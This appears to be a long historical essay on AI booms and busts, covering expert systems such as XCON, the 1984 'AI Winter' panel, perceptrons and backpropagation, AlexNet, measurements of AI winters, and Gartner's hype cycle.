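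The claim that AI would need a human body has held up badly for language. Models without one usually generalize from text in ways that people find sensible, perhaps because the people who wrote the text had bodies and wrote about what mattered to them. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith accepts much of Dreyfus's case against symbolic AI and thinks machine learning copes better with a messy world. But he argues that learned systems still lack judgment, because nothing matters to them. This is hard to score as a forecast, since a system might pass any particular test even if nothing mattered to it.

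## The expert systems collapse and the warnings before it

In the 1980s, companies began paying for the kind of hand-written rules that Dreyfus had criticized. An expert system worked well at one large company, and investors paid for many more like it. Buyers then found that they couldn't afford to keep the systems up to date. That expense was enough to collapse the market by the early 1990s, without anyone needing to prove that rules had a limit.

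### XCON

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose their own components, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. Employees had to check every order for missing or incompatible parts and work out where everything would go. DEC had tried to automate this with ordinary programs and failed. John McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) describes how he succeeded with XCON, which he built at Carnegie Mellon University.

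McDermott studied two manuals, questioned a DEC engineer and wrote about 250 rules in three months, enough to handle simple orders. He guessed that the program already held about half the knowledge it needed. When DEC's specialists explained its mistakes on harder orders, they usually mentioned several other things they knew, and McDermott wrote rules for those too. Five months later the program had 750 rules, so the special cases had taken twice as many rules as the basic task.

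DEC started using XCON in January 1980. According to Communications of the ACM, the company later claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reports a saving of $25 million from XCON alone. It adds that for several years XCON was the only expert system in commercial use by which other companies could judge the technology.

### Why changes get harder

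An expert system compares its rules with the facts it has so far, picks a rule that fits, and carries it out, which changes the facts. It then starts again. When several rules fit, a program like XCON picks the most specific one. Suppose a much smaller program has two rules for filling a cabinet:

1. If a part is waiting and a slot is free, put the part in the slot.
2. If a part is waiting and no slot is free, add another cabinet.

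The company then introduces a disk drive that overheats unless the slot next to it is empty, so a programmer adds a third rule:

3. If the waiting part is a hot drive and two neighboring slots are free, put the drive in one and leave the other empty.

This works at first, because rule 3 is more specific than rule 1. But when the next ordinary part arrives, rule 1 puts it in the empty slot. And if a hot drive arrives when only one slot is left, rule 3 doesn't apply, so rule 1 puts the drive there, where it overheats. To handle this one new product, the programmer now has to make rule 3 mark its empty slot as reserved and change both of the original rules. Rule 1 must no longer use reserved slots or place hot drives, and rule 2 must add a cabinet whenever the remaining slots are unsuitable.

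In an expert system with three rules, it is easy to see which ones interfere with each other. With 480 rules there are about 115,000 pairs that might interfere, and with 6,200 there are about 19 million. Most pairs are harmless, partly because John McDermott grouped XCON's rules by subtask, but a programmer has to know which ones aren't. In the early years McDermott could add new abilities while hardly changing the old rules. Even so, the program filled up with duplicates and roundabout methods, and in 1980 his team rewrote it, cutting 750 rules to about 500. The figure of 480 rules usually given for XCON's first release probably refers to this rewritten version.

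DEC had to keep updating XCON because the company's products kept changing. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that the program had 6,200 rules by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year. That is roughly a dozen changes every working day. XCON still performed well, but it was becoming so hard to modify that DEC was writing a successor in a new language.

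Maintaining expert systems also required specially trained staff. DEC's first maintenance group needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, to learn to maintain XCON, according to *R1 And Beyond*, an account by Polit, a DEC employee. The company then set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. By 1989 it had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems.

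Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who led the development of the first expert systems, put XCON's upkeep at $2.7 million a year in 1987 dollars. He gave the figure at a meeting of the industry's pioneers, transcribed in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018). If DEC's claims about savings are even roughly right, XCON easily paid for itself. But a company that saved a tenth as much and needed a similar staff would have gained little or lost money, so XCON was a poor guide to what most buyers could expect.

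### Where the money came from

In 1982 the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason with stored knowledge and understand ordinary language. Feigenbaum warned Americans that Japan might overtake them in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. Other governments responded with their own programs, including Alvey in Britain, where AI was recovering from the Lighthill report, and ESPRIT in Europe.

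The American response was DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about a billion dollars over the following decade. Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s* quotes the 1983 plan, which offered the prospect of "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" for reconnaissance and attack. The plan assumed that existing AI methods were nearly ready for large-scale use and mainly needed faster computers.

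Private investment followed, and one founder recalled that a new expert system company seemed to form every week. Two companies that grew out of MIT sold *Lisp machines*, expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp, the programming language most American AI researchers used.

Brad Allen of Inference, which sold tools for building expert systems, told the Computer History Museum that the company was taking in a million dollars a month almost as soon as it shipped its product. He called this an illusion, because the buyers were early adopters finding out what the technology could do, and federal money had distorted companies' idea of their market.

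### "The Dark Ages of AI"

In August 1984, near the height of the boom, the main American AI society held a panel at its annual meeting in Austin, Texas. The society's magazine printed the transcript a year later as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who built XCON) opened by describing "deep unease" among experienced researchers, then sketched a worst case for the next five years.

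| Drew McDermott's worst case for 1989 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses as autonomous vehicles "fail to roll" | The vehicle met its targets, but DARPA ended its development in November 1987 and then shifted money away from AI |
| The Fifth Generation project goes nowhere and Japan's government immediately leaves computing | The project fell well short of its goals but ran until 1992, and the government kept funding computing research |
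| Every startup fails | Many closed, sold out or changed products by the early 1990s, and a few prospered |
| Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all other companies lose interest | Many companies gave up on expert systems, but DEC was still maintaining its own in 1989 |
| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | Money became scarce, but some government funding continued |
| Researchers rename their projects | This was common by the 1990s |

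McDermott said that some people called this condition the "AI Winter", an allusion to nuclear winter, the hypothesis that smoke from a nuclear war would cool the planet. He didn't think his scenario "very likely to happen, nor even a milder version of it", but he wanted researchers to prevent it by disciplining themselves and educating the public.

The other speakers disagreed about how disappointment might spread. Roger Schank, also of Yale, thought the opinions of big business mattered, and that those of the press and public hardly did. Large companies were filling AI groups with people who had read a book or two. He expected that when these groups produced little, company presidents would complain to officials near the top of the Defense Department, who would then cut research funding. He also feared that building products was drawing people away from the science, which he thought was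 nowhere near finished.

John McDermott, who built XCON, doubted that disappointed customers would abandon expert systems. He expected them to learn what the technology could do and keep the systems that helped. Someone in the audience then asked for examples of successful expert systems other than XCON. McDermott named several, but for those outside DEC he couldn't say how much anyone used them or how much money they saved.

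Ronald Ohlander, who managed AI programs at DARPA, predicted a shakeout among both the makers of AI machines and the expert system companies, but he expected government funding to hold steady or grow. A DARPA program in speech understanding had lost its funding in the 1970s, and he put the chances of a repeat at "nil", partly because the agency's director, Robert Cooper, was so enthusiastic.

B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University expected an "AI dusk", in which the bubble would shrink without bursting. He criticized the belief that running more rules would be enough to make a program intelligent, and warned that people would blame AI when badly trained builders failed. Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for Science, thought sensational coverage would pass without much effect on serious decision makers. Marvin Minsky was not on the panel, though later accounts sometimes credit him with giving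 the warning alongside Schank.

### From 1987 on

The online chronology *AI winter* dates the collapse of the Lisp machine market to 1987. The software vendor eGain gives the usual explanation, that ordinary computers had become powerful enough to make Lisp machines obsolete. This explains the hardware companies' troubles but not the whole collapse. XCON had always run on general-purpose computers. Paul Harmon, who wrote a newsletter on the industry, pointed out at the 2018 meeting that expert system tools for PCs and mainframes faded at about the same time. If expensive hardware had been the main obstacle, sales of the PC tools should have risen.

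The pioneers at that meeting still disagreed about what went wrong. Harmon thought there had never been much demand. Doug Lenat, the founder of Cyc, blamed tools so complicated that customers turned off the advanced features, then found the rest too weak to be worth the cost. Feigenbaum said that corporate research groups bought the software readily, but the departments that ran everyday computing refused to risk using it. These explanations are compatible, since few customers can profit from a product that needs rare specialists.

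DARPA's autonomous vehicle was an eight-wheeled truck built by the defense contractor Martin Marietta. At its demonstration in November 1987, it reached the required 20 kilometers an hour and steered around plastic trash cans in the road (Roland and Shiman 2002, *Strategic Computing*). The next day, a panel of officials and researchers reviewed the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon complained that the company spent much of its effort "shopping" for existing techniques that would get it through the next demonstration, instead of combining the new ones that DARPA was paying universities to develop. DARPA took the panel's advice and ended the vehicle's development.

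Staff changes also mattered. Cooper left DARPA in July 1985, and Ohlander left that summer. Another online history, *Strategic Computing Initiative*, recounts that Jack Schwartz took over the agency's computing office in November 1987 and cut its AI funding. By then, an official, Stephen Squires, had drafted a plan to redirect work on new computers toward scientific calculation. Ohlander had correctly predicted a shakeout among companies, but his confidence in government funding had depended on a few people staying in their jobs.

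Renaming began earlier than Drew McDermott's scenario suggested. At the 1984 panel, a man from one of the fifty largest American companies said his group was already trying to drop the term "AI" and to say "knowledge systems" instead of "expert systems". Some vendors later sold much the same technology as "business rules". These rules were easier to collect because most came from a company's existing manuals rather than from interviews with specialists.

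### Why databases lasted

Relational databases, which store information in linked tables, reached the market at about the same time as expert systems. According to Communications of the ACM, both began with researchers who had a bold idea that others doubted, built impressive prototypes, and founded companies to sell the software. Oracle, which sold relational databases, became one of the world's most successful businesses, while no expert system company came close.

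The pioneers offered two main reasons why databases did better than expert systems. Brian McCune, who built expert systems for the military, said that databases replaced systems that nearly every company already had, whereas most companies had never used anything like an expert system. Denny Brown of Teknowledge, an expert system company, pointed to SQL, the language that the leading database companies shared. McCune and Harmon doubted that a standard would have saved expert systems, since standards usually emerge after a technology has succeeded.

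Another difference was probably that expert systems were harder to maintain than databases. A clerk can add a customer to a database without knowing how the software works, but adding a rule to XCON took someone with months of training. Expert systems were also easy to build into other products. Feigenbaum recalled that some Oracle employees came to one of his tutorials in the mid-1980s and concluded by the afternoon coffee break that they could put the same technology in their own software.

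### Was it an accurate forecast?

Drew McDermott is famous for accurately predicting a collapse of AI that he had actually described as unlikely. Events were closer to the "milder version" he had also called unlikely than to his full scenario, although Communications of the ACM has since claimed that the apocalypse took place "just as described". Several companies survived, Japan stayed in computing, and the autonomous vehicle did drive. His scenario deserves credit for naming particular projects and setting a date, which few warnings do, but he was wrong about how likely it was.

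The panelists had good reason for concern, because they knew the industry had one proven product, too few trained people, and sponsors who expected quick results. Schank gave the clearest account of how disappointed customers could lead to lost research money. The cutbacks at DARPA didn't closely match his account, since disappointing projects, budget cuts and new managers seem to have mattered more than complaints from executives.

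McDermott's scenario was mainly about money and reputation. Its technical failures, such as vehicles that wouldn't move, mattered because they would drive sponsors away. It did not include a general halt in AI progress. Schank came closer to predicting a plateau when he warned of "dark ages" if people stopped doing science. That part of the warning largely proved wrong. Speech recognition progressed well within Strategic Computing itself. In 1994, *Artificial Intelligence*, a trade report from that year's meeting of the same society, described a computerized reading coach that children preferred to a teacher, and remarkable success in translating restricted texts such as company manuals.

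## Neural networks written off and revived

While the market for expert systems was collapsing, some researchers were returning to neural networks, which most of the field had dropped in the 1960s. By 2000 most of the field had dropped them again. The networks of each period had real limits, some of which critics proved in the 1960s. But many people mistook these for limits of the whole approach and stopped working on it.

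### The perceptron and "exclusive or"

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, designed the Mark I Perceptron. Its camera fed a layer of intermediate units through fixed wiring, and each unit received signals from at most a tenth of the pixels. The machine learned only by adjusting the weights on the connections from these units to the outputs.

Each output was a *threshold unit*, which multiplied every incoming signal by a weight, added the results, and gave 1 if the total exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. After a wrong answer, the training procedure moved the weights of the active inputs up or down to correct the total. Rosenblatt showed that if any set of weights could do a task, the procedure would find one in a finite number of steps.

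For some tasks there are no such weights. "Exclusive or" takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should give 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a threshold unit with weights a and b and threshold t could compute it. Then:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ t.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so a > t.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so b > t.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so a + b ≤ t.

Since a and b are each greater than t, a + b is greater than 2t. And since t isn't negative, 2t is at least as large as t. So a + b > t, which contradicts the last line.

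One extra unit between the inputs and the output, called a *hidden unit*, solves the problem. It switches on only when both inputs are 1. If each input has a weight of 1, the hidden unit has a weight of −2, and the output has a threshold of 0.5, then a single active input produces a total of 1 and turns the output on. Two active inputs produce 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the output stays off.

Researchers knew all this by 1961, according to Olazaran (1991) in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, but they lacked a reliable way to train hidden units. The right answer specifies what the network should output, but not what each hidden unit should do. Bernard Widrow, who led a rival project at Stanford, told Olazaran that his group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded".

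### What *Perceptrons* proved

Minsky and Papert's famous critique in *Perceptrons* (1969) went well beyond the exclusive-or function. They allowed a perceptron to have intermediate units, as Rosenblatt's did, but mostly required each unit to depend on a small part of the image. Without some such restriction, a single unit could compute the whole answer, leaving nothing to study.

Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can tell whether the number of black points in an image is odd or even only if at least one unit receives signals from every point. With two points, this task is the exclusive-or function. They also studied *connectedness*, which is whether a figure is all in one piece. On a grid of 100 by 100 points, determining connectedness takes units that each depend on many hundreds of points.

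The proof is short for perceptrons whose units each cover only a small circle. It uses a long figure in two pieces. A certain change at either end joins the pieces, but making both changes leaves two pieces again. No unit covers both ends, so each change adds separately to the output's total. To classify the figures correctly, the perceptron needs each change alone to raise the total past the threshold. Both changes together then raise it further, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the last figure as connected. The problem is again exclusive or, with the two ends of the figure as the inputs.

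Minsky and Papert also made an early claim about a scaling wall. They wrote that perceptrons usually did well on very simple problems but got much worse as tasks got harder, and that a larger machine or a longer run seldom helped much. This was a summary of other people's experiments rather than a theorem.

Minsky and Papert proved almost nothing about networks with several trainable layers. Olazaran quotes the passage in which they offer "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and call confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem. They added that someone might yet find a good learning procedure.

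Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that perceptron researchers had only ever seen the single-layer machine as "a temporary handhold". He pointed out that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots. That is a fair defense of the perceptron as a model of human vision, but a weaker defense of it as a technology, because ordinary computer programs could do both tasks it failed.

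### Whether the book ended the research

According to the Open University, Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* is often credited with ending the perceptron's generous funding. Minsky said in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons, "but our book put a stop to those".

Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved and found that most had already left neural network research. Widrow's group had moved to antennas and signal processing in the mid-1960s. Another group, at the Stanford Research Institute, ran out of money for neural networks in 1966 and turned to robotics. Marvin Denicoff, who funded AI research at the Office of Naval Research, recalled that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger grants well before the book appeared. Rosenblatt still continued his research, working on a machine called Tobermory that was meant to see, hear and speak, until he died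 in a boating accident in 1971.

Olazaran sees Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* as the last push toward abandoning neural networks. He argues that its theorems did not justify giving up on networks with more layers, and that people read it that way because symbolic AI was already dominant and had the Defense Department's money. Papert partly agreed. In his 1988 essay *One AI or Many?*, he retold the episode as Snow White, with symbolic AI wanting DARPA's funds for itself and sending him and Minsky to kill its sister, neural network research.

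Olazaran is right about the faulty inference, but he probably understates the technical problem. His school of sociology holds that technical superiority never explains who wins a scientific controversy. Yet his own interviews show that the people who knew multilayer networks best could not train them, and Widrow gave this as his reason for leaving.

### Training the hidden units

A solution became widely known in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their work on backpropagation. Rosenblatt had used the term in 1962 for a similar idea but had no good way to carry it out. Paul Werbos developed an equivalent method in the 1970s and, by his own account, offered it to Minsky, who wasn't interested.

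The method depends on a small change to the units. A threshold unit jumps from 0 to 1, so a slight change to one of its weights usually has no effect, and the training procedure can't tell which direction would help. Rumelhart and his colleagues replaced the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. If a unit's output is o, the slope of the simplest such curve at that point is o(1 − o). Training then repeats four steps:

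1. Present an example and calculate each layer's outputs in turn.
2. For each output unit, subtract the actual output from the correct one and multiply by the slope. The result is the unit's error signal.
3. For each hidden unit, take the error signal of every unit it feeds, multiply it by the weight of the connection, add up the results, and multiply by the hidden unit's own slope.
4. Change each weight by a small constant times the error signal of the unit it leads to, times the input it carried.

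Suppose a hidden unit outputs 0.6 and feeds two output units through weights of 2 and −1. If the output units' error signals are 0.10 and 0.05, their weighted sum is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. The hidden unit's slope is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so its error signal is 0.15 × 0.24 = 0.036. Because this is positive, training raises the weights on the hidden unit's active inputs, and the unit will respond slightly more strongly to the same example next time.

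Learning was slow. One tiny network needed 2,232 presentations of examples to learn exclusive or, and another needed 45,200 to learn to tell whether an odd or even number of its four inputs were on. In a new 1988 edition of their book, Minsky and Papert asked whether the second result was good or bad, and warned that methods of this kind deteriorate on larger problems.

Despite these doubts, DARPA funded neural network research that year, though cautiously. A study for the agency led to a proposal for $390 million over eight years, but DARPA approved $33 million over 28 months. Craig Fields, its deputy director of research, called the program a gamble. It rested on the belief that large networks would do well on large problems even though small ones did little on small problems, and he admitted that the theory wasn't good enough to support this.

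### The second decline

For the next two decades, experience mostly supported the pessimists. One difficulty was the *vanishing gradient*. At every layer, backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the slope of the smooth curve that had made hidden units trainable. That slope, o(1 − o), is never more than one quarter. Unless large weights make up for this, a signal that passes back through ten layers shrinks to at most (1/4)¹⁰ of its size, or about a millionth. The layers nearest the input then hardly learn, which made it hard to use many layers.

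Networks also needed more examples than most researchers had. A network with many weights can memorize a small training set without learning anything that applies to new cases, and most collections of labeled images held at most tens of thousands of pictures. In their 2003 paper *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt considered a large training set the most important factor, and created extra examples by distorting the ones they had. But more examples meant longer training, and a serious experiment could already take days or weeks.

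Meanwhile, researchers had an attractive alternative in the *support vector machine*, which separates two classes of examples by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. It can draw curved boundaries by comparing examples through a suitable mathematical function. Its training problem has a single best solution, which a computer can reliably find, whereas a neural network may settle on a different solution each time it is trained, and a worse one than the best possible. Support vector machines also worked well with only a few thousand examples, which was all many researchers had.

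AI textbooks reflected the low status of neural networks. In her 1983 textbook, one of the two most popular, Elaine Rich took two sentences to dismiss programs that learn from a random network, saying that none had met "with any degree of success". The standard 1995 textbook gave neural networks more space, one chapter of 27, according to Communications of the ACM.

By 2000 neural networks were unfashionable even at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference. Simard and colleagues recall the organizers noticing that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, and papers with "support vector machines" more likely. Researchers with fresh ideas had perhaps moved to the newer methods, so prejudice may not have been the only cause. Either way, the pattern would have discouraged students from choosing to work on neural networks.

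Some groups kept working on neural networks. Hinton had left the United States for the University of Toronto, partly because he objected to computer scientists taking part in the Reagan administration's "Star Wars" missile defense program. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research started a small program, led by Hinton, that brought together researchers who still believed in neural networks, including Yann LeCun in New York and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal. In 2009 Hinton and two students applied neural networks to speech recognition in a summer project at Microsoft. Within months they matched a system the company had been developing for more than a decade.

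### ImageNet, 2012

ImageNet is a collection of web photographs that its creators at Princeton and Stanford paid online workers to label. Its annual contest used about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, including many breeds of dog. A program could make five guesses for each test image, and it scored an error if none was right.

The winning program in 2011 had an error rate of 25.8%. In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a neural network, later named AlexNet, and its error rate was 15.3%. The runner-up had 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. Like most entries at the time, it relied on visual features that people had designed by hand.

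AlexNet had about 60 million trainable weights in eight layers. Its makers trained it for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, which were sold for playing video games. Such cards perform many simple calculations at once, and a neural network consists almost entirely of simple calculations.

AlexNet's central ideas were old. It learned by backpropagation, and its design descended from LeCun's digit readers of the late 1980s. Some details were new or had only recently caught on. Most of its units passed on any positive total unchanged and turned a negative one into zero. The slope for a positive total was therefore 1, compared with at most one quarter for the older sigmoid function, so error signals shrank much less as they traveled back through the layers. Training also switched off a random half of the units in some layers for each example, which made it harder for the network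 to memorize the training data.

Data and computing power had changed far more, and better units alone would not have produced AlexNet's result in 2000. Training AlexNet took very roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. A desktop computer from 2000 that performed a billion operations a second would have needed about sixteen years. There was also no suitable collection of training images at the time.

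### Were the skeptics of 2000 wrong?

The theorems in *Perceptrons* still hold, but its conjecture about extra layers was wrong, and so was the 1988 warning that training multilayer networks would deteriorate on large problems. The damage the book did is easy to exaggerate, because if AI researchers had taken up Werbos's method in the mid-1970s, their computers would have struggled with even toy problems.

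The skeptics of 2000 had better evidence than Minsky and Papert had for their conjecture. For a researcher with a few thousand examples and one computer, a support vector machine was the sensible choice. It would have been unreasonable to expect anyone to foresee that video game sales would fund the hardware or that the web would supply the training images.

But concluding that neural networks were finished was a mistake. Banks had been using them to read checks since 1996, so they plainly worked where there was enough data. People in computing also knew that processors had been getting cheaper for decades. The evidence supported a forecast that neural networks would keep losing as long as datasets and computing power stayed limited. By 2009 neither condition held, since ImageNet had been published and programmers could use graphics cards for general calculation. Most of the field took three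 more years to notice, partly because so few people were still working on neural networks.

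## Whether AI winters and hype cycles show up in data

Popular histories describe AI as going through a regular cycle of boom and bust, usually with one winter from 1974 to 1980 and another from 1987 to 1993. People who expect the current boom to end badly often cite this cycle. The data support one long slump, beginning in the late 1980s, but give much less support to an earlier one or to the idea that new technologies in general rise, crash and recover along a predictable curve.

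### Five ways to measure a winter

If a winter is a long fall in funding and interest, at least five kinds of figures might reveal it.

| Indicator | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Research funding | One sponsor's cuts may hurt a few laboratories while other sponsors spend more |
| Society membership | Some members are only curious, and researchers can leave a society without leaving the field |
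| Conference attendance | Trade visitors come and go, and researchers move to new specialist conferences |
| Publications | Authors may avoid an unfashionable label, and science as a whole keeps growing |
| Word frequency in books | Critics use the term too, and a change of name looks like a loss of interest |

Attendance is especially hard to interpret. Buchanan (2005), in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI*, recalls that the expert systems boom drew crowds to the national conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Trade shows at the conference, along with advertising in the association's magazine, earned AAAI a substantial income. Some of the people who later stopped attending were therefore probably buyers and sellers, and their absence doesn't show that research declined. The more recent figures in Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at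 major artificial intelligence conferences* (2026) include people who join online, so attendance can jump because a conference has added an online option.

The growth of computing as a whole also matters. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later, according to Communications of the ACM. AI could have grown quickly over that decade and still become a smaller share of computing.

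### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

The historian Thomas Haigh thinks AI winters and hype cycles do not show up in data. In Communications of the ACM, he looks at the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). In 1973, the year of the Lighthill report, SIGART had 1,241 members, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what were supposedly the coldest five years of the first winter, it had 3,500. Its growth rate rose from about 19% a year before the report to about 23% a year after it.

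ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by the end one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART. But computer science degrees also grew by about 20% a year. Neither comparison suggests an AI winter. AI was gaining ground within ACM, though perhaps only keeping pace with the supply of new graduates.

Haigh's other series is the frequency of the phrase "artificial intelligence" in a large collection of English-language books. It stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, recovered by 1970 and then rose steadily until 1980. This fits poorly with the popular account, in which the mid-1960s were a golden age and the late 1970s were a winter.

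Neither series measures funding, which is the best argument for the older account. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) confirms that DARPA provided most of the country's support for AI from the 1960s through the 1990s. DARPA at first concentrated on MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, and later added the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). One MIT project had $2.3 million a year and spent about a third of it on AI. When DARPA began to ask for military results, the laboratories it favored could suffer badly while SIGART kept signing up members elsewhere. SRI's robot project, for example, lost its DARPA funding.

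The older account is also right about Britain. The government used the Lighthill report to justify ending support for AI in all but two universities, according to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser quotes.

Haigh answers that researchers at the elite laboratories later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, so their bad years came to be remembered as the whole field's. That is plausible, but even the insiders disagree about the period. Nils Nilsson, who worked at SRI and should have felt the cuts as much as anyone, described roughly 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes", because the promise of useful applications kept overall funding up. The computer scientist Danny Hillis found MIT's laboratory growing explosively when he visited as a freshman in 1974. By the time he joined as a graduate student a few years later, people were finding that their simple demonstrations didn't extend to larger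 problems.

As Hillis's memory suggests, researchers did become less ambitious in the 1970s, which can happen even while a field keeps recruiting. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, and another 32% expected them in twenty to fifty years. Muehlhauser finds that after about 1973 few experts discussed such machines as a medium-term possibility. One collection of published forecasts contains only three from 1971 to 1992. He warns that the collection is small and probably biased, but the histories he read also describe researchers becoming more cautious.

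The 1970s were a winter for British AI and American machine translation, and an anxious time at a few famous laboratories. The evidence for a winter across AI as a whole is weak, but a full account of what every sponsor spent could change that, because membership lists are a poor measure of funding.

### The slump after 1986

Most indicators show a downturn in the late 1980s. Nilsson (2010) writes that AAAI's membership fell gradually and leveled off at 4,000 to 5,000 by 1996. Advertising in its magazine and the number of companies and government agencies with stands at AI conferences also fell. DARPA's budget for basic AI and Strategic Computing research dropped by about a third, from $47 million in 1987 to $31 million in 1989. The cuts were uneven. Nilsson lost one of his own projects, while Carnegie Mellon received more money for speech understanding and autonomous vehicles.

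By 2010 the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared in books less than a third as often as at its peak and was still becoming rarer, according to Communications of the ACM. The field's prestige fell as well. AI researchers had won three of the first ten Turing Awards, the highest honor in computing, but sixteen committees in a row passed over the field between 1995 and 2010.

There is less agreement about when this winter ended, though the usual date is 1993. Nilsson says it lasted "only for a season", by which he means a season of renewed effort rather than hibernation. Haigh calls it a two-decade slump. Conference attendance fits Haigh's account, since it hit bottom around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. But Nilsson was thinking of ideas, and researchers kept producing new ones.

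Word counts probably exaggerate the slump, because many researchers had changed what they called their work. The main conference on neural networks began in 1987, as the winter was starting, and by the 2010s it was much larger than AAAI's. In 2011, according to Communications of the ACM, the chair of the leading European AI conference invited machine learning specialists to help select its papers, but few were interested. A count of work labelled "AI" that year would have missed these specialists, whose methods were about to become dominant.

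Teaching hardly suffered. Haigh has found no sign that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left the field in large numbers. In 1991 ACM and another professional society published a model curriculum that listed AI and robotics among ten subjects for every computer science student, with as many lecture hours as databases. The sharp fall in money and commercial interest is well documented, but research fell less, and its decline is much harder to measure.

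### Spring in South Korea

South Korean AI research boomed during the supposed global winter. Shin (2018), in *Hangul and the “Spring” of Artificial Intelligence Research in South Korea*, counted Korean books and articles from 1981 to 2000 with the keywords "brain", "neuro" or "artificial intelligence", and found steady growth throughout. The count is loose, since "brain" and "neuro" must also include many medical publications and Korean research was expanding in general, but the history behind it is persuasive.

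Several Korean researchers came home in 1985 after studying in the United States and formed Korea's first AI association, led by Kim Jin-Hyung, a computer scientist with a UCLA doctorate. They had seen what exaggerated promises did to the field in America. In May 1986, Kim complained in the association's newsletter about inflated success stories.

The government wanted to make computers accessible to everyone, but using one meant learning English commands and an awkward keyboard. Kim and his colleagues hoped to let people write by hand instead. The Korean alphabet, Hangul, combines 14 consonants and 10 vowels into blocks, many of which look alike and are difficult for a program to tell apart. Some researchers tried neural networks, with money from government and industry. Results were mixed, and they partly blamed computers that couldn't run a network's many units in parallel. Still, in 1994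 they hosted an international conference with 300 papers from twenty countries.

Shin's later article, *The Spring of Artificial Intelligence in Its Global Winter*, compares this history with the usual dates for the AI winter, 1987 to 1993. South Korea did only a small share of the world's research, so its experience doesn't offset the slump elsewhere, but it suggests that a winter depends on what particular sponsors have been promised. Korean sponsors had not spent the early 1980s buying expert systems, and they had a practical reason to keep paying for research.

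That leaves one clear slump across several countries in seventy years of AI research, and one case is too few to estimate how often winters happen or when the next will come.

### Gartner's curve

Gartner, an American company that advises businesses on technology, has a more general theory. Since 1995 its analysts have placed new technologies on a curve called the *hype cycle*, which has five phases:

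1. **Innovation trigger:** a breakthrough or demonstration attracts attention, often before there is anything to buy.
2. **Peak of inflated expectations:** publicity about early successes persuades many companies to try the technology.
3. **Trough of disillusionment:** trials disappoint, interest falls and some suppliers fail.
4. **Slope of enlightenment:** the remaining suppliers improve their products, and buyers learn where they are useful.
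5. **Plateau of productivity:** the technology goes into mainstream use.

Gartner's "plateau" is a level of acceptance, and a technology that reaches it may still be improving quickly.

The horizontal axis of Gartner's hype cycle chart is time. Gartner first labeled the vertical axis "visibility" and later "expectations". These are different things, since a scandal makes a product more visible but lowers what people expect of it. The chart has no units and no published formula that would let an outsider calculate where a technology belongs.

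Gartner's analysts have explained the hype cycle's shape as the sum of two curves. One is excitement, which rises and falls, and the other is the technology's maturity, which rises slowly, then faster, then levels off. If excitement about a product falls from 10 in its second year to 1 in its fifth, while its maturity rises from 1 to 3, the total falls from 11 to 4, which is a trough. If maturity rises to 10 instead, the total is 11 in both years, and the trough may never appear. The trough therefore depends on how fast the technology matures, which a buyer would want to know in advance.

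By 2010, Gartner was tracking more than 1,600 technologies, but academics had paid little attention to its hype cycle method. That year, in *Scrutinizing Gartner's Hype Cycle Approach*, Martin Steinert and Larry Leifer of Stanford objected that the model adds excitement and maturity, which are different kinds of quantity, so it is unclear what their sum is supposed to measure.

### How many technologies complete the cycle?

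In *The Hype Cycle Model* (Technological Forecasting and Social Change, 2016), Ozgur Dedehayir and Steinert tested the model by following 46 technologies through Gartner's successive reports. If the model is right, a technology should move forward along the curve from one report to the next. They found enough inconsistencies to recommend that researchers keep studying peaks and disappointments, but not necessarily with this model.

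That test was lenient because Gartner's analysts place each technology on a curve that already has a peak and a trough, so their charts can't show a technology that simply grew. A stricter test would be to measure expectations independently, for example by counting news stories or investments, and then look at the shape of the resulting curve.

In 2016, the investor Michael Mullany read through Gartner's annual hype cycle charts for emerging technologies since 2000. He found more than 200 technologies, of which over 50 appeared in only one year. Only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, had moved along the curve roughly as expected.

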